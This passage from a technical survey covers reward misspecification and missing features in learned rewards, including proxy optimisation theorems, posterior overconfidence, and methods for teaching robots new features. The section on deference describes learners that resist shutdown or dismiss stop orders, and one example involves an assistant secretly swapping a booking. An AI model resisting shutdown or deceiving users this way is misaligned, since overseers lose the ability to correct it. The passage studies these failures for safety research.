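Their example is a recommender system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the community's well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Suppose no attribute can fall below zero, the proxy includes only the first two, and the system starts at $(1, 1, 7, 7)$ with a utility of 16. As the system shifts resources evenly from the last two attributes to the first two, the proxy score keeps rising, but utility rises only until it reaches 20 at $(5, 5, 5, 5)$. It then falls to about 14.1, when the first two attributes reach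 7.07 and the others reach zero.

### Does an incomplete objective always do harm?

The restaurant example doesn't meet the condition of Theorem 2, even though it ends badly. Without the lower bounds, one could move money from food to staff forever, staying within the budget and raising the true reward. The theorem is about whether every incomplete proxy is dangerous, and in this example one of them is harmless. A learner that received only $x_2$ would choose $(0, 1)$, which is the best outcome. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* uses almost the same case to show that an incomplete proxy and the true utility can reach their maximum at the same outcome.

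Neth makes two objections to the compactness condition. First, it does not guarantee a loss, because the lower bounds on the attributes may prevent one. Suppose true utility is $x + y$, the budget is $2^x + 2^y \le 20$, and neither attribute can be negative. A robot that maximises $x$ ends with a utility of about 4.25, which is a loss if it started at $(3, 3)$ but a small gain if it started at $(2, 2)$. Second, the condition excludes every utility function with a lowest possible value, although optimising a proxy can still do plenty of harm under such functions.

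He proposes two conditions instead. Minimal Balance holds when every best feasible state has at least one left-out attribute above its minimum. Optimising the proxy drives all the left-out attributes to their minimums, so it can't reach any of the best states. Actual Balance holds when some left-out attribute is above its minimum now, and its fall to the minimum would make things worse than they are, whatever happened to the other attributes. In that case, optimising the proxy leaves things worse than they were at the start.

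Actual Balance seems the more useful condition, because people can often judge it without knowing the full utility function. In the restaurant, no state with $x_2 = -5$ has a reward above −4, so a learner that receives only food quality will do harm from any starting point with a reward above −4. If the learner receives only staff treatment, even Minimal Balance fails, because the best state has food quality at its minimum. These results show where optimisation ends, but not how fast it gets there.

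A proxy that includes every attribute can still be dangerous if it weighs them wrongly. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) prove that such a proxy can select the worst of the efficient states, those where raising one attribute means lowering another.

### When the harm is small

A missing feature does little harm if it stays tied to the visible ones whatever the learner does. Suppose that staff treatment had to equal half of food quality, perhaps because good cooks leave any kitchen that mistreats them. The best point within the budget would then be $(2/3, 1/3)$. The learner would choose this point and correctly predict a reward of $4/3$. It would still be wrong about why the restaurant is good, but this mistake would not lower the reward.

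More generally, if the learned reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the true reward for every outcome the learner can choose, choosing the outcome with the highest predicted reward loses at most $2\varepsilon$ of true reward. In the worst case, the learner overrates its choice by $\varepsilon$ and underrates the best outcome by $\varepsilon$. In the restaurant example, the error is $x_1 - 2x_2$, which is zero on the trend line and 16 at $(6, -5)$. An accurate fit to past restaurants is little evidence that this error is small at outcomes unlike them.

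So it matters a lot whether the learner selects from existing options or creates new ones. If it picks the restaurant with the best food out of a thousand drawn in the same way as the training data, staff treatment there should still average half of food quality, because selecting on $x_1$ does not change the average of $x_2$ at a given $x_1$. But the trend may not extend to extreme cases, for example if the few kitchens with extraordinary food got there by overworking people. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) relates this risk to how often a proxy has extreme errors. As extreme errors become more common relative to extreme values of the true goal, the correlation between proxy and goal among the highest-scoring options falls to zero. It can then turn negative, so stricter selection makes the outcome worse.

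Weak optimisation also limits the harm. Suppose the restaurant starts at $(0.2, 0.1)$, with a true reward of 0.4 and 0.7 of its budget unspent. If the learner spends the unused money on food, the true reward rises to 1.1 at $(0.9, 0.1)$. After that, each further unit of food takes one unit away from staff and lowers the true reward by 1. The reward falls back to 0.4 at $(1.6, -0.6)$, so a learner that stops before that point leaves the true reward higher than it was at the start.

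Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove a related result, Goldilocks' Law, in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. In their model, a parameter $\lambda$ sets how far the learner may depart from a default behaviour in pursuit of the proxy. Even if a proxy can carry very little information about the true reward, some proxy and some $\lambda > 0$ do better on average than the default, provided only that the best default policies sometimes differ in how well they turn out. Marklund and colleagues mention two such limits that developers already use: keeping a language model close to its pretrained version during later training, and stopping training early.

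The theorem doesn't provide a way to find the right $\lambda$, and the learned reward doesn't help. In the restaurant, the prediction rises by 2 for every unit of food, whether the learner is spending unused money or taking money from the staff.

### Limiting the damage without the missing feature

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse two remedies that leave the proxy incomplete. One is to make the robot hold every left-out attribute constant. If the proxy equals the true utility with those attributes fixed at their current values, every gain in the proxy is a gain in true utility. From $(0.2, 0.1)$, the restaurant learner would stop at $(0.9, 0.1)$. This remedy is difficult to apply because the robot has no features for the things it must leave alone. Some researchers have tried to get around this by penalising large changes to the world in general, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect a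 robust version to be hard to build.

In the other remedy, people replace the proxy at regular intervals or switch the robot off. This gives no guarantee if the robot is wasteful, because it might destroy a great deal of a left-out attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy. The best worst-case strategy is then to switch it off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient robot, which lowers a left-out attribute only as far as the proxy benefits. They also define the sensitivity of attribute $i$ as

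$$\frac{\partial U/\partial s_i}{\partial C/\partial s_i},$$

the utility gained per unit of cost. If $U$ is concave, $C$ is convex and the proxy contains the $J$ most sensitive attributes, any gain in the proxy close to the current state is also a gain in true utility. In the restaurant, the sensitivities are 1 for food and 2 for staff treatment, so a proxy with room for only one attribute should contain staff treatment.

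The attributes' sensitivities may change as the attributes do, so the guarantee holds only if the robot changes the world slowly enough for people to update the proxy in time. Combining the remedies gives a stronger result. If each new proxy contains the most and least sensitive attributes and the robot holds all the others constant, the process converges to the best feasible state.

Neth replies that people would have to measure each attribute whenever its turn came and know how much it contributes to true utility. If they could do that, they would have little reason to use a proxy. He thinks it is more realistic to stop the robot when things seem to be getting worse and then try to design a better proxy. This requires less of people, though they can still miss a delayed decline or blame it on the wrong cause.

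### Which missing feature to add first

If someone can add features, it would help to know which gap is the most dangerous. Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, propose a measure for a learner that imitates an expert. The true reward is $w^*\cdot\phi(s)$, with $w^*$ scaled to length 1, but the learner receives only $A\phi(s)$. The matrix $A$ is its view of the world, and might simply delete some of the features. The teaching risk is

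$$\rho(A; w^*) = \max_{Av = 0,\ \|v\|\le 1} w^*\cdot v.$$

A vector $v$ with $Av = 0$ is a change in the features that does not affect what the learner receives. The teaching risk is the largest effect that such a change, of length at most 1, can have on the true reward. It is 0 if the learner receives everything that matters to the reward and 1 if it receives none of it. In the restaurant example, $w^* = (1, 2)/\sqrt5$ and the learner cannot detect changes in $x_2$, so the risk is $2/\sqrt5 \approx 0.89$. If the learner received only $x_2$, the risk would be $1/\sqrt5 \approx 0.45$.

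The learner imitates by matching the expert's feature expectations, the discounted feature totals that Abbeel and Ng used, as far as its own view allows. Let $\mu_E$ and $\mu_L$ be the true feature expectations of the expert and the learner. If the two match perfectly in the learner's view, their difference is undetectable, and the definition gives

$$|w^*\cdot(\mu_E - \mu_L)| \le \rho(A; w^*)\,\|\mu_E - \mu_L\|.$$

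Suppose an expert runs the restaurant at $(0, 1)$. An imitator that receives only food quality will reproduce $x_1 = 0$, but it may let staff treatment fall to −5. The distance between the two outcomes is 6, so the bound is $6 \times 2/\sqrt5$. On the reward's original scale this is 12, which equals the drop in reward from 2 to −10. If the learner matches the expert only approximately, the bound gains a term for the mismatch that the learner could have detected.

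When a learner has a restricted view, an expert's best behaviour may not be the best demonstration. Haug and colleagues describe a corridor of five cells, where the reward rises from −1 at the left end to 1 at the right. The learner can detect only whether it is in the middle cell. An ideal expert goes right and alternates between the last two cells. A learner can match this demonstration perfectly by going left and alternating between the first two, but this gives the worst result. If the expert instead alternates between the middle cell and the one to its right, the learner's worst matching behaviour is to alternate between the middle cell and the one to its left, which is much less bad.

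Haug and colleagues then let a teacher add features one at a time from a fixed list, each time choosing the one that reduced the teaching risk most. They tested this on 20-by-20 grids divided into 100 blocks, with random rewards and 70 candidate features. Over 100 runs, the learner performed much better than when the teacher chose features at random. Choosing whichever feature would most improve the learner's performance worked slightly better, but the teacher had to simulate the learner's training with every remaining candidate. On a smaller grid with a few valuable blocks and a few harmful ones, the teaching-risk method usually started with a feature for one of those blocks.

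The bound is often too pessimistic. Many learners with a high teaching risk did well, especially when distant rewards counted almost as much as immediate ones, because a learner then only needed to know one good place to go. The method also requires the teacher to know both the true weights and the learner's features, so it can rank missing features only after someone has identified them.

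## Can a learner notice that a feature is missing?

A learner might be able to detect a gap in its features by itself, but rising uncertainty is not a reliable warning sign. A learner that keeps a probability for every reward it considers, instead of settling on one, usually becomes more sure when none of them fits.

### Why uncertainty gives no warning

A Bayesian learner starts by giving each hypothesis a probability. After each observation, it multiplies each hypothesis's current probability by the chance the hypothesis gave that observation, then rescales the results so they add to 1. The rescaling causes the problem because it keeps only how the hypotheses compare with one another and loses how well any of them predicted the observations.

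Suppose a person always picks the more accurate of two answers, and the more accurate answer is the longer one in 60% of pairs. The learner receives only length and considers two hypotheses. The first is that the person likes long answers and picks the longer one 90% of the time. The second is that the person likes short answers and picks the longer one 10% of the time. Each long choice multiplies the odds on the first hypothesis by 9, and each short choice divides them by 9. Starting from even odds, six long choices out of ten give odds of $9^2 = 81$ to 1 for the first hypothesis, or a probability of 98.8%. Sixty out of a hundred give odds of about $10^{19}$ to 1.

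By then the learner is practically certain, but its average loss is $-0.6\ln 0.9 - 0.4\ln 0.1 \approx 0.98$. This is worse than the 0.69 it would get by always predicting fifty-fifty, but the update does not compare the two losses.

More data do not help, because belief concentrates on the hypotheses with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth. This divergence is the extra average loss from predicting with a false hypothesis instead of the true probabilities, and here it is 0.31 for "likes long answers" and 0.75 for "likes short answers". Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006) proved in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* that belief concentrates this way even in some models with infinitely many parameters, so a very flexible model is not exempt if it excludes the truth.

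*Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (Berk, 1966) gives the classical result: belief ends up within a set of hypotheses, which may have several members, and it need not settle on any one of them. In the example, this happens if the accurate answer is the long one in exactly half of the pairs. After a hundred pairs, one kind of choice leads by about eight on average, which is enough for odds of 43 million to 1. Later the other kind takes the lead, and the learner becomes just as certain of the opposite.

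### Estimating whether any hypothesis fits

What the learner needs is a measure of absolute fit. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, get one from a parameter that most methods fix in advance. They model the person as noisily rational, meaning that better options are more likely but not certain. If a path $\xi$ has feature totals $\Phi(\xi)$ and cost $\theta\cdot\Phi(\xi)$, the probability that the person demonstrates it is

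$$P(\xi\mid\theta,\beta) = \frac{e^{-\beta\,\theta\cdot\Phi(\xi)}}{\sum_{\xi'} e^{-\beta\,\theta\cdot\Phi(\xi')}},$$

where the sum runs over the paths the person could have chosen. At $\beta = 0$ the person chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows the person almost always chooses the cheapest path. Doubling every weight and halving $\beta$ changes nothing, so Bobu and colleagues fix the length of $\theta$ at 1 to make values of $\beta$ comparable.

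The robot then keeps a joint belief over $\theta$ and $\beta$ and updates it after each demonstration. If some $\theta$ explains what the person did, belief moves to that $\theta$ with a high $\beta$. If none does, the most probable $\beta$ is low for every $\theta$, and the robot can treat this as a sign that its hypothesis space is too small. At $\beta = 0$, every $\theta$ predicts the same behaviour, so the demonstration doesn't change the robot's belief about $\theta$.

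In the example with long and short answers, the learner had in effect fixed $\beta$ at $\ln 9 \approx 2.20$. If it can revise $\beta$, a 60% share of long choices lowers the estimate to $\ln 1.5 \approx 0.41$, and an even split lowers it to zero. The even split is now a sign of a problem, whereas before it led the learner to unwarranted certainty. The 60% case is more worrying because the learner still concludes that the person likes long answers, only less consistently.

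Bobu and colleagues found the same pattern with people. Twelve participants guided a robot arm as it carried a cup of coffee past a laptop, from a shelf to a table. The robot had features for efficiency, distance from the table and distance from the laptop. It compared 19 sets of weights on these features at nine levels of $\beta$, using 1,500 sampled paths to approximate all the paths a person might have chosen.

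When participants tried to keep the cup away from the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations made the robot highly confident in the right weights. When they tried to keep it away from their own bodies, for which the robot had no feature, the robot's belief spread over all the weights at the lowest values of $\beta$. But from a different starting position, some of the paths that avoided the person also avoided the laptop, and the robot confidently concluded that the person was protecting the laptop. Other participants took a route that did not avoid the laptop, and pooling all 12 demonstrations lowered the robot's confidence.

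A learner can also signal that a feature is missing when none is. The robot added up the cup's distance from the table along the whole path, so the ideal demonstration lowered the cup to table height immediately and then slid it along. Most people lowered it gradually. A single demonstration therefore looked like a poor attempt at something, even though the robot had the right feature, and the robot needed all twelve demonstrations to identify the goal clearly.

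For pushes on a moving arm, the full calculation is too slow. The robot instead uses the comparison behind the cautious learning rule from the 2018 study, between the push $u$ and the smallest push $u^*$ with the same effect on the known features:

$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2\lambda\,(\|u\|^2-\|u^*\|^2)},$$

where $k$ is the number of joints and $\lambda$ the price of effort. With seven joints and $\lambda = 1$, a push with $\|u\|^2 = 10$ gives 3.5 if the smallest sufficient push has $\|u^*\|^2 = 9$, but only about 0.44 if it has $\|u^*\|^2 = 2$. Someone who pushes mostly sideways probably isn't trying to lower the arm.

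In recorded pushes from another 12 people, $\hat\beta$ was significantly higher when the robot had the feature they were correcting (p = 0.0017). The 2020 paper also reports that in the user study, the cautious rule made the robot's weights move around less during learning when the feature was missing (p = 0.0025), without significantly hurting learning when it was present. But to set up the rule, the researchers needed examples where they already knew whether the robot had the relevant feature.

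According to Bobu and colleagues, the biggest limitation is that when a robot's features can't represent a person's preference, the robot can mistake that preference for slight noise. A richer hypothesis space makes this more likely, because it is more likely to contain some hypothesis that explains any given input fairly well. Only plentiful, varied input can rule out every such hypothesis. Their experiments used three features, and the problem is mildest when the hypothesis space is that small.

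They also point out that a low $\beta$ may mean that the model of the person is wrong, rather than the list of features. But a wrong model of the person need not lower $\beta$. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts because the flashy packet is the only one they notice. A robot that assumes the shopper also saw the cheaper packet will infer a taste for flashy packaging, which explains the purchase perfectly. Freedman and colleagues note that such an error is easy to detect only when the person picks something that the robot thought impossible.

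### Obedience as a test

Another way to test the features is to check whether the learner would have followed the orders it receives. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) simulated a person who orders one of ten actions at each step, sometimes mistakenly, and a robot that uses the orders to estimate the reward weights. The robot then takes the action its estimate rates highest. If its model is right, a robot that acts on its full Bayesian estimate does at least as well on average as one that obeys every order, because it can overrule mistaken orders.

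In simulations, a robot with too few features was less obedient than it should have been and could perform worse than one that always obeyed. A robot with extra, irrelevant features was more obedient than it would have been with the right ones, but it eventually reached the best possible performance. Milli and colleagues conclude that it is much safer to give a robot too many features than too few.

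The robot disobeys because some options can't rank first under any weighted sum of its features. In the earlier example of four pieces of advice described by frankness and warmth, no weights could put the balanced one first. A robot with only those two features will therefore never give the balanced advice, however often a person orders it.

Milli and colleagues base their method for detecting missing features on a proof about robots that use the maximum likelihood estimate (the weights that make the orders most probable). Such a robot will follow the first order it receives whenever some set of weights makes that order the best. They have to cap the size of the weights because the estimate would otherwise grow without limit. To check its features, the robot obeys its first ten orders and works out whether it would have followed each one if that order had come first. If it often would not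 have, its features are probably inadequate, and it keeps obeying. In simulations, this robot did better than one without the check when features were missing, and equally well when none were.

Extra features make the robot safer to begin with, but they also make this test weaker, for the same reason that a rich hypothesis space weakens the $\beta$ method. With ten actions and one feature, only the actions with the highest and lowest values of that feature can ever come first, so a robot whose feature had nothing to do with the orders would agree with about two in ten orders. With nine features in general position, any of the ten actions can come first, so a robot that lacked just one of the ten features in these simulations would pass the test every time.

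### Losing the reason to defer

The most important order a person can give is to stop. A learner that is unsure about the reward has a reason to obey, because the order is evidence that carrying on would be bad. Suppose the restaurant learner thinks customers are equally likely to want Italian or Japanese food. A right guess is worth 6, a wrong guess is worth −10, and being switched off is worth 0. Guessing is worth −2 on average, so the learner prefers to let people switch it off.

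Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, argues that this reason can disappear when the learner's model is wrong. In his example, a robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth either 2 or −50, depending on a fact that only the person knows. A shutdown is worth 0. One robot in ten has a sign error in its reward function and values the risky action at 2 or 54. The faulty robot can still learn something about the hidden fact from the person's order to stop, but it values the risky action above a shutdown either way, so it carries on. It causes the loss of 50 in 5% of games, an average loss of 2.5 per game. Since no game can earn more than 2, the person would do better not to play.

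A missing feature can do the same. If food quality is the restaurant learner's only feature, its estimate of how much people value good food may be uncertain, but every positive weight favours moving more money from staff to food. When the owner orders it to stop because of how it treats the staff, the only explanation its features allow is that the owner made a mistake.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument about "fully updated deference" extends the problem to learners that are uncertain to begin with. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes the argument and an exchange between Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell, whose research centre favours building machines that are uncertain about human preferences. The learner that is deciding between Italian and Japanese food does better to stay on, find out which food people want and collect the 6 than to switch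 off. Once it has the answer, it has no further reason to defer, and if it can foresee this, it has a reason to resist shutdown now. Resisting does no harm if one of its hypotheses is true, but it does a lot of harm if they are all false, for example because the owner's objection was about the staff.

Russell replied that a learner could become certain of a terrible reward only if its designers had given every better one a probability of zero. He argued that even if they had excluded the true reward, they might have included one so close that maximising it gives people 99.9% of what they could have had. Yudkowsky answered that a learner stops investigating when it expects no more useful evidence, which can happen long before it is certain. He also expects any learning rule that people can currently write down to end up far from human values.

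According to Astral Codex Ten, the disagreement is over whether the learner could end up with a wrong model that can't be corrected. Missing features make that more plausible than Russell's 0.1% suggests. His figure describes what happens after the learner has maximised its reward, and the restaurant learner chose a terrible outcome even though it fit past restaurants closely.

Detection could help here, since an order to stop that fits none of the learner's hypotheses should lower $\beta$. But the benefit depends on what the learner does next. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot might stop and ask for clarification, or dismiss the input and carry on with its task. It is sensible to dismiss an odd push on a coffee cup, but a robot that dismisses an order to stop fails in the way Carey describes. Someone has to decide in advance that unexplained orders to stop are binding, because the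 learned reward will not supply that rule.

Carey also shows how the obedience test can fail completely. Suppose a person always orders the better of two actions, but the robot's description merges the two, and the robot performs the worse one whenever it chooses the merged action. The merging causes this error but also hides it, because the robot still predicts every order perfectly. It therefore passes the test and then does the wrong thing indefinitely. For example, if the better action is shutting down, the robot never shuts down.

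He therefore prefers a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately and that works even if the rest of the system is wrong. The learner must also have no incentive to bypass the module, and the simple remedies he tried did not reliably ensure this. For example, a large reward for shutting down made the robot shut down even when it was working properly. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward can meet a standard list of requirements for accepting correction in every environment of a certain class. It proposes separate safety rewards that take strict priority over the task. The learner would not have to notice that the task reward lacks a feature, but the safety rewards need reliable features of their own.

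### Noise and missing features in language reward models

In a Bradley–Terry reward model, the scale of the scores plays the same role as $\beta$. If the features explain people's choices poorly, training produces small score differences and a loss close to 0.69. Careless labels have the same effect. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that the share of noisy labels in public preference datasets ranges from minor to nearly 50%. It also argues that the noise depends on the prompt, with more disagreement on complex or ambiguous ones. A prompt that needs a missing feature may therefore look like a noisy one.

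Asking several people about the same pair can distinguish random choices from a missing feature. Suppose people pick the long answer in 60% of pairs. If they choose at random with that probability, two people who see the same pair will agree 52% of the time ($0.6^2 + 0.4^2$). If accuracy decides every choice, they will always agree. A model that receives only length has the same loss in both cases, but in the second the labels are consistent and the loss comes from the missing accuracy feature.

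Recent work on uncertainty makes a related distinction between disagreement among people and a model's ignorance of what they think. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (2026), which studies language models that grade responses, defines error as the distance between the predicted distribution of labels and the actual distribution in the pool of annotators, so a model that correctly predicts a 60–40 split has zero error. Training on labels of annotator disagreement helps considerably in separating the two. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.785 for its estimate of ambiguity with such labels and 0.523 without them.

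These methods still use the model itself to estimate what it doesn't know. The score in the work on graders measures how much a new label would reveal about the model's parameters. The score is zero if all the model's hypotheses make the same prediction, even a wrong one. Training several models and checking whether they disagree has the same weakness. *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (2026) found that eight image classifiers agreed on 83.5% of images, and that those images covered the full range of human disagreement.

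*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) combines disagreement among models with disagreement among annotators, and makes a system more cautious when either is high. It assumes that these two signals limit how wrong the reward can be. In the example with long and short answers, people agree about every pair, and any number of models trained only on length would also agree, so both signals would be zero even though the reward would be wrong.

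Cases in which people agree with one another but the model disagrees with them are more informative. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared reward models and language-model graders with human judgements on responses that differed in a particular respect. For vagueness and jargon, the models disagreed with people more than half the time. Random labelling errors alone would not normally produce such frequent disagreement, so there is a systematic cause. That cause may not be a missing feature, because the model may have the right feature and fail to use it.

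A related check needs no new labels. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) looks for rewrites that preserve the meaning of the responses but reverse the model's preference. Such reversals show that the model relies on wording. A model that cannot detect accuracy could still pass by preferring the same wrong answer in every phrasing.

Even a systematic misfit need not come from the features. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs an example with four responses, three of which form a cycle in which people prefer $b$ to $d$ 98% of the time, $d$ to $c$ 94% of the time and $c$ to $b$ 64% of the time. No scores can reproduce a cycle, whatever features the learner has. In this example, people on average prefer the responses in one group to those in another, but the best-fitting Bradley–Terry reward gives the less preferred group the higher mean score.

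People can also agree because they make the same mistake, as Anca Dragan, a co-author of all three robot studies above, points out in her talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment* (Dragan, 2024). She recommends keeping a distribution over rewards because it helps with spurious correlations, but says that it does not correct systematically biased feedback. One of her examples is an assistant that secretly replaces someone else's restaurant booking with the user's. Users who see only the confirmation will approve, and more of their labels would only make the approval look more reliable. These users don't see the feature that matters either, so comparing the model with them cannot reveal that it is missing.

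## Can people teach a learner new features?

A person who knows which feature is missing still has to convey it to the learner. Demonstrations and comparisons do this poorly because each one reflects everything the person cares about at once. Several research groups have therefore asked people for more specific input, such as movements that show one feature changing or corrections in plain words. Only some of these methods give the learner a new feature. The others help it weigh features it already has, which reduces underdetermination but not misspecification.

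### Showing a feature by moving through it

Suppose a robot arm that carries coffee has no feature for its distance from a laptop. Bobu and colleagues ask a person to guide the arm from a position where the feature is strongest to one where it is weakest, for example from directly above the laptop outwards until the distance feels safe. They call this movement a feature trace. The person doesn't have to give any numbers, but the feature must never rise along the way.

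A neural network then learns a function $\phi_{\text{new}}(s)$ that reproduces the order. Its input $s$ is the raw state, such as the coordinates of the robot's joints and of nearby objects. If $s$ comes before $s'$ in a trace, $s$ should have the higher value, and the network gives this the probability

$$P(s \succ s') = \frac{e^{\phi_{\text{new}}(s)}}{e^{\phi_{\text{new}}(s)} + e^{\phi_{\text{new}}(s')}} = \sigma\big(\phi_{\text{new}}(s) - \phi_{\text{new}}(s')\big).$$

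This is the Bradley–Terry model with a single feature in place of the reward. Training minimises

$$L = -\sum_{\text{ordered}} \ln P(s \succ s') \;-\; \lambda \sum_{\text{equal}} \big[\ln P(s \succ s') + \ln P(s' \succ s)\big].$$

The first sum runs over all pairs of states from the same trace. The second runs over pairs that should have equal values: the starting points of any two traces, and the end points of any two traces. Each pair in the second sum contributes least to the loss when its two values are equal. Without this sum, the loss would not relate the values in one trace to those in another.

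A few traces provide a lot of data. In the main experiments, a trace had 31 states on average, which gives $31 \times 30/2 = 465$ ordered pairs. Ten such traces give 4,650 ordered pairs and 90 equal pairs.

However, the order of the points in a trace does not determine how much the feature's value changes between them. A feature that falls steadily with distance and one that falls steeply near the laptop both satisfy every comparison in a trace that moves straight outwards. The two would trade off differently against the other features in a weighted sum, and the trace does not show which is right.

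Bobu and colleagues first taught six features themselves and tested each one on 10,000 states that the arm could reach, many of them far from any trace. Four traces were enough to teach height above the table and distance from the laptop. A feature that penalised passing over or between two objects needed more traces, and the network still learned only its general shape. Training on positions and orientations together was also surprisingly hard, because the two were correlated in ways that had nothing to do with the feature. The researchers therefore gave the network only the relevant one, so a designer still had to decide part of what each feature could depend on.

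They compared the method with deep inverse reinforcement learning, in which a network learns the whole reward from the raw state and demonstrations. In one set of tests where the robot lacked a single feature, rewards built on traces were closer to the true reward than the deep method's rewards at every amount of data (p < 0.0001), even though a demonstration contained about twice as many states as a trace. Adding demonstrations did not consistently bring the deep method's rewards closer to the true reward.

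Twelve volunteers then taught three features by dragging a simulated arm with a mouse, because the pandemic prevented them from using the real one. Their features were much closer to expert quality than to random functions. When one feature was missing, their traces still led to better rewards than deep inverse reinforcement learning from an expert's demonstrations on the real arm. But this advantage disappeared when the robot started with no features and its reward consisted entirely of volunteer-taught ones. Bobu and colleagues suggest treating this result with caution because the competing method had better data. Errors adding up across several rough features could also explain it.

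The volunteers all had technical backgrounds, and the researchers told them which features to teach. The study therefore didn't test the harder part, which is whether someone annoyed with the robot can work out what is bothering them. Some features are also too abstract for the method. Bobu and colleagues give the example of comfort, which a person may recognise without knowing how to move the robot's arm from a more comfortable position to a less comfortable one.

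### Learning a feature from comparisons alone

If people can't say or show what is missing, a learner might still extract it from their choices. Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021), in *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, tried this with simulated driving. Their reward had four hand-written features (staying in lane, keeping speed, heading and avoiding collisions) and a fifth that a small neural network computed:

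$$r(s) = w_{\text{hand}}\cdot\phi_{\text{hand}}(s) + w_{\text{net}}\,\phi_{\text{net}}(s).$$

Training adjusted the network and all the weights together so that the reward predicted which of two drives a person preferred. Fifteen licensed drivers each answered 100 questions for training and validation, then 75 more as a test. The fifth feature made the predictions more accurate for fourteen of them, by 2% to 21%. It helped most where the hand-written features had predicted badly.

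The exception was the driver whose choices the four original features had predicted best. The new feature did not improve accuracy for this driver, and the route that scored highest with it included was unsafe. A flexible feature can therefore do harm when the existing features leave little to explain.

Katz and colleagues also show how the inputs limit a learned feature. Their network received the distance between the two cars but not which one was ahead, so the feature it learned for one driver had the same value whether the driver was in front of the other car or behind it. When they added an input that depended on whether the gap was growing or shrinking, the feature showed that this driver preferred to be in front.

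The person supplies very little information in this method, so the learned features are hard to interpret. They mixed speed, heading and collision avoidance differently for each driver. The method also chose its questions using only the four original features, so it could not select pairs that would isolate what was missing.

### Asking about features by name

When a feature already has a name, we can ask people about it. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) used mushrooms with six features, such as colour, shape and smell. They asked people which of two mushrooms they preferred, and also which had the better colour, the better smell, and so on. The loss was an average of two Bradley–Terry losses, one for whole mushrooms and one for single features.

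They also asked people to describe what had mattered to their choice, and treated any feature a person didn't mention as irrelevant. A learner can then generate more comparisons from the same answer. If someone prefers $(0, 1)$ to $(10, 2)$ and mentions only the first feature, they should also prefer $(0, 2)$ to $(10, 1)$. When a person mentions one feature out of six and the two mushrooms differ on all of them, swapping the other five in every combination produces 32 comparisons, including the original.

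People may leave out a feature because the options happen not to differ in it, though. Someone choosing between two harmless mushrooms probably won't mention poison. Peng and colleagues allow for this by swapping only the values that occur in the pair. If both mushrooms are harmless, the swap changes nothing, whereas a learner that filled in arbitrary values would conclude that poison doesn't matter.

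In simulations, the combined method needed the fewest comparisons to reach an accurate reward, and its lead was greatest when only one of the six features mattered. A study with 36 people gave similar results. Those who answered questions about every feature took longer than those who only compared mushrooms (p = 0.03). Oddly, those who also described their reasons did not take significantly longer, even though they had more to do, but with twelve people per group this may be chance. Participants worked from reward functions the researchers gave them, so the study measured how well people can communicate an assigned preference.

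A robot can also choose which features to ask about. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) assumes that a feature someone controls carefully varies little from one demonstration to the next. A feature that varies widely may be one the person neglected or one that nobody cares about. The method uses a language model to judge which features are relevant to the task, and the robot asks for new demonstrations of the neglected ones. The robot may therefore never ask about a person's unusual priorities.

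The sequel, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), replaces the new demonstrations with comparisons. The robot keeps what it learned about the carefully demonstrated features, discards what it learned about the neglected ones, and assumes that the weights of irrelevant ones are near zero. It then picks the pair of movements whose comparison should most reduce its remaining uncertainty, usually one that differs in a neglected feature. It can also tell the person which feature to focus on.

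In simulated tasks with a stove or a cup of coffee, the corrected starting point improved the robot's performance by 13.0% after five questions, compared with standard question selection. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions in one of the stove tasks. In a study with 12 people, the corrected starting point and the explanations each improved the learned reward significantly (p < 0.001 for both), and combining them helped more than the sum of their separate effects. The robot in this study received the correct list of neglected features, so the result doesn't show how well the method works when the robot has to find them itself.

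In the simulations, when only one feature had been neglected, performance with explanations rose at first and then fell as the robot gave that feature too much weight. If people judge two movements only by distance from a person, their answers contain no information about how much that distance matters compared with keeping the cup upright. One participant also said they weren't sure how much to prioritise the feature over the others.

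Both methods need a list of candidate features. They are useful when the right feature is on the list but the data contain little information about it, which may well be the more common problem. If the right feature isn't on the list, the robot can't ask about it.

### Describing a feature in words

With a language model, a learner isn't limited to the list, because the model can turn a sentence into a new feature. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes a system called FLEX that works this way. When a user tells a robot not to spill coffee on their laptop, the language model first checks whether the existing features cover this. If they don't, it names a new feature, distance from the laptop, and writes a program to compute it. It then infers the user's goal and may broaden the feature to all electronic devices. Last, it removes features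 that seem irrelevant, such as distance from a wooden bowl. Demonstrations then determine the weights.

The researchers tested FLEX on routes through a small grid with obstacles. They scored each route from 0 for the worst possible to 1 for the best.

| Method | Needs a new feature | Needs a broader feature | Needs a feature removed | Needs all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only adds features | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.69 |
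| Only removes features from a long list | 0.95 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
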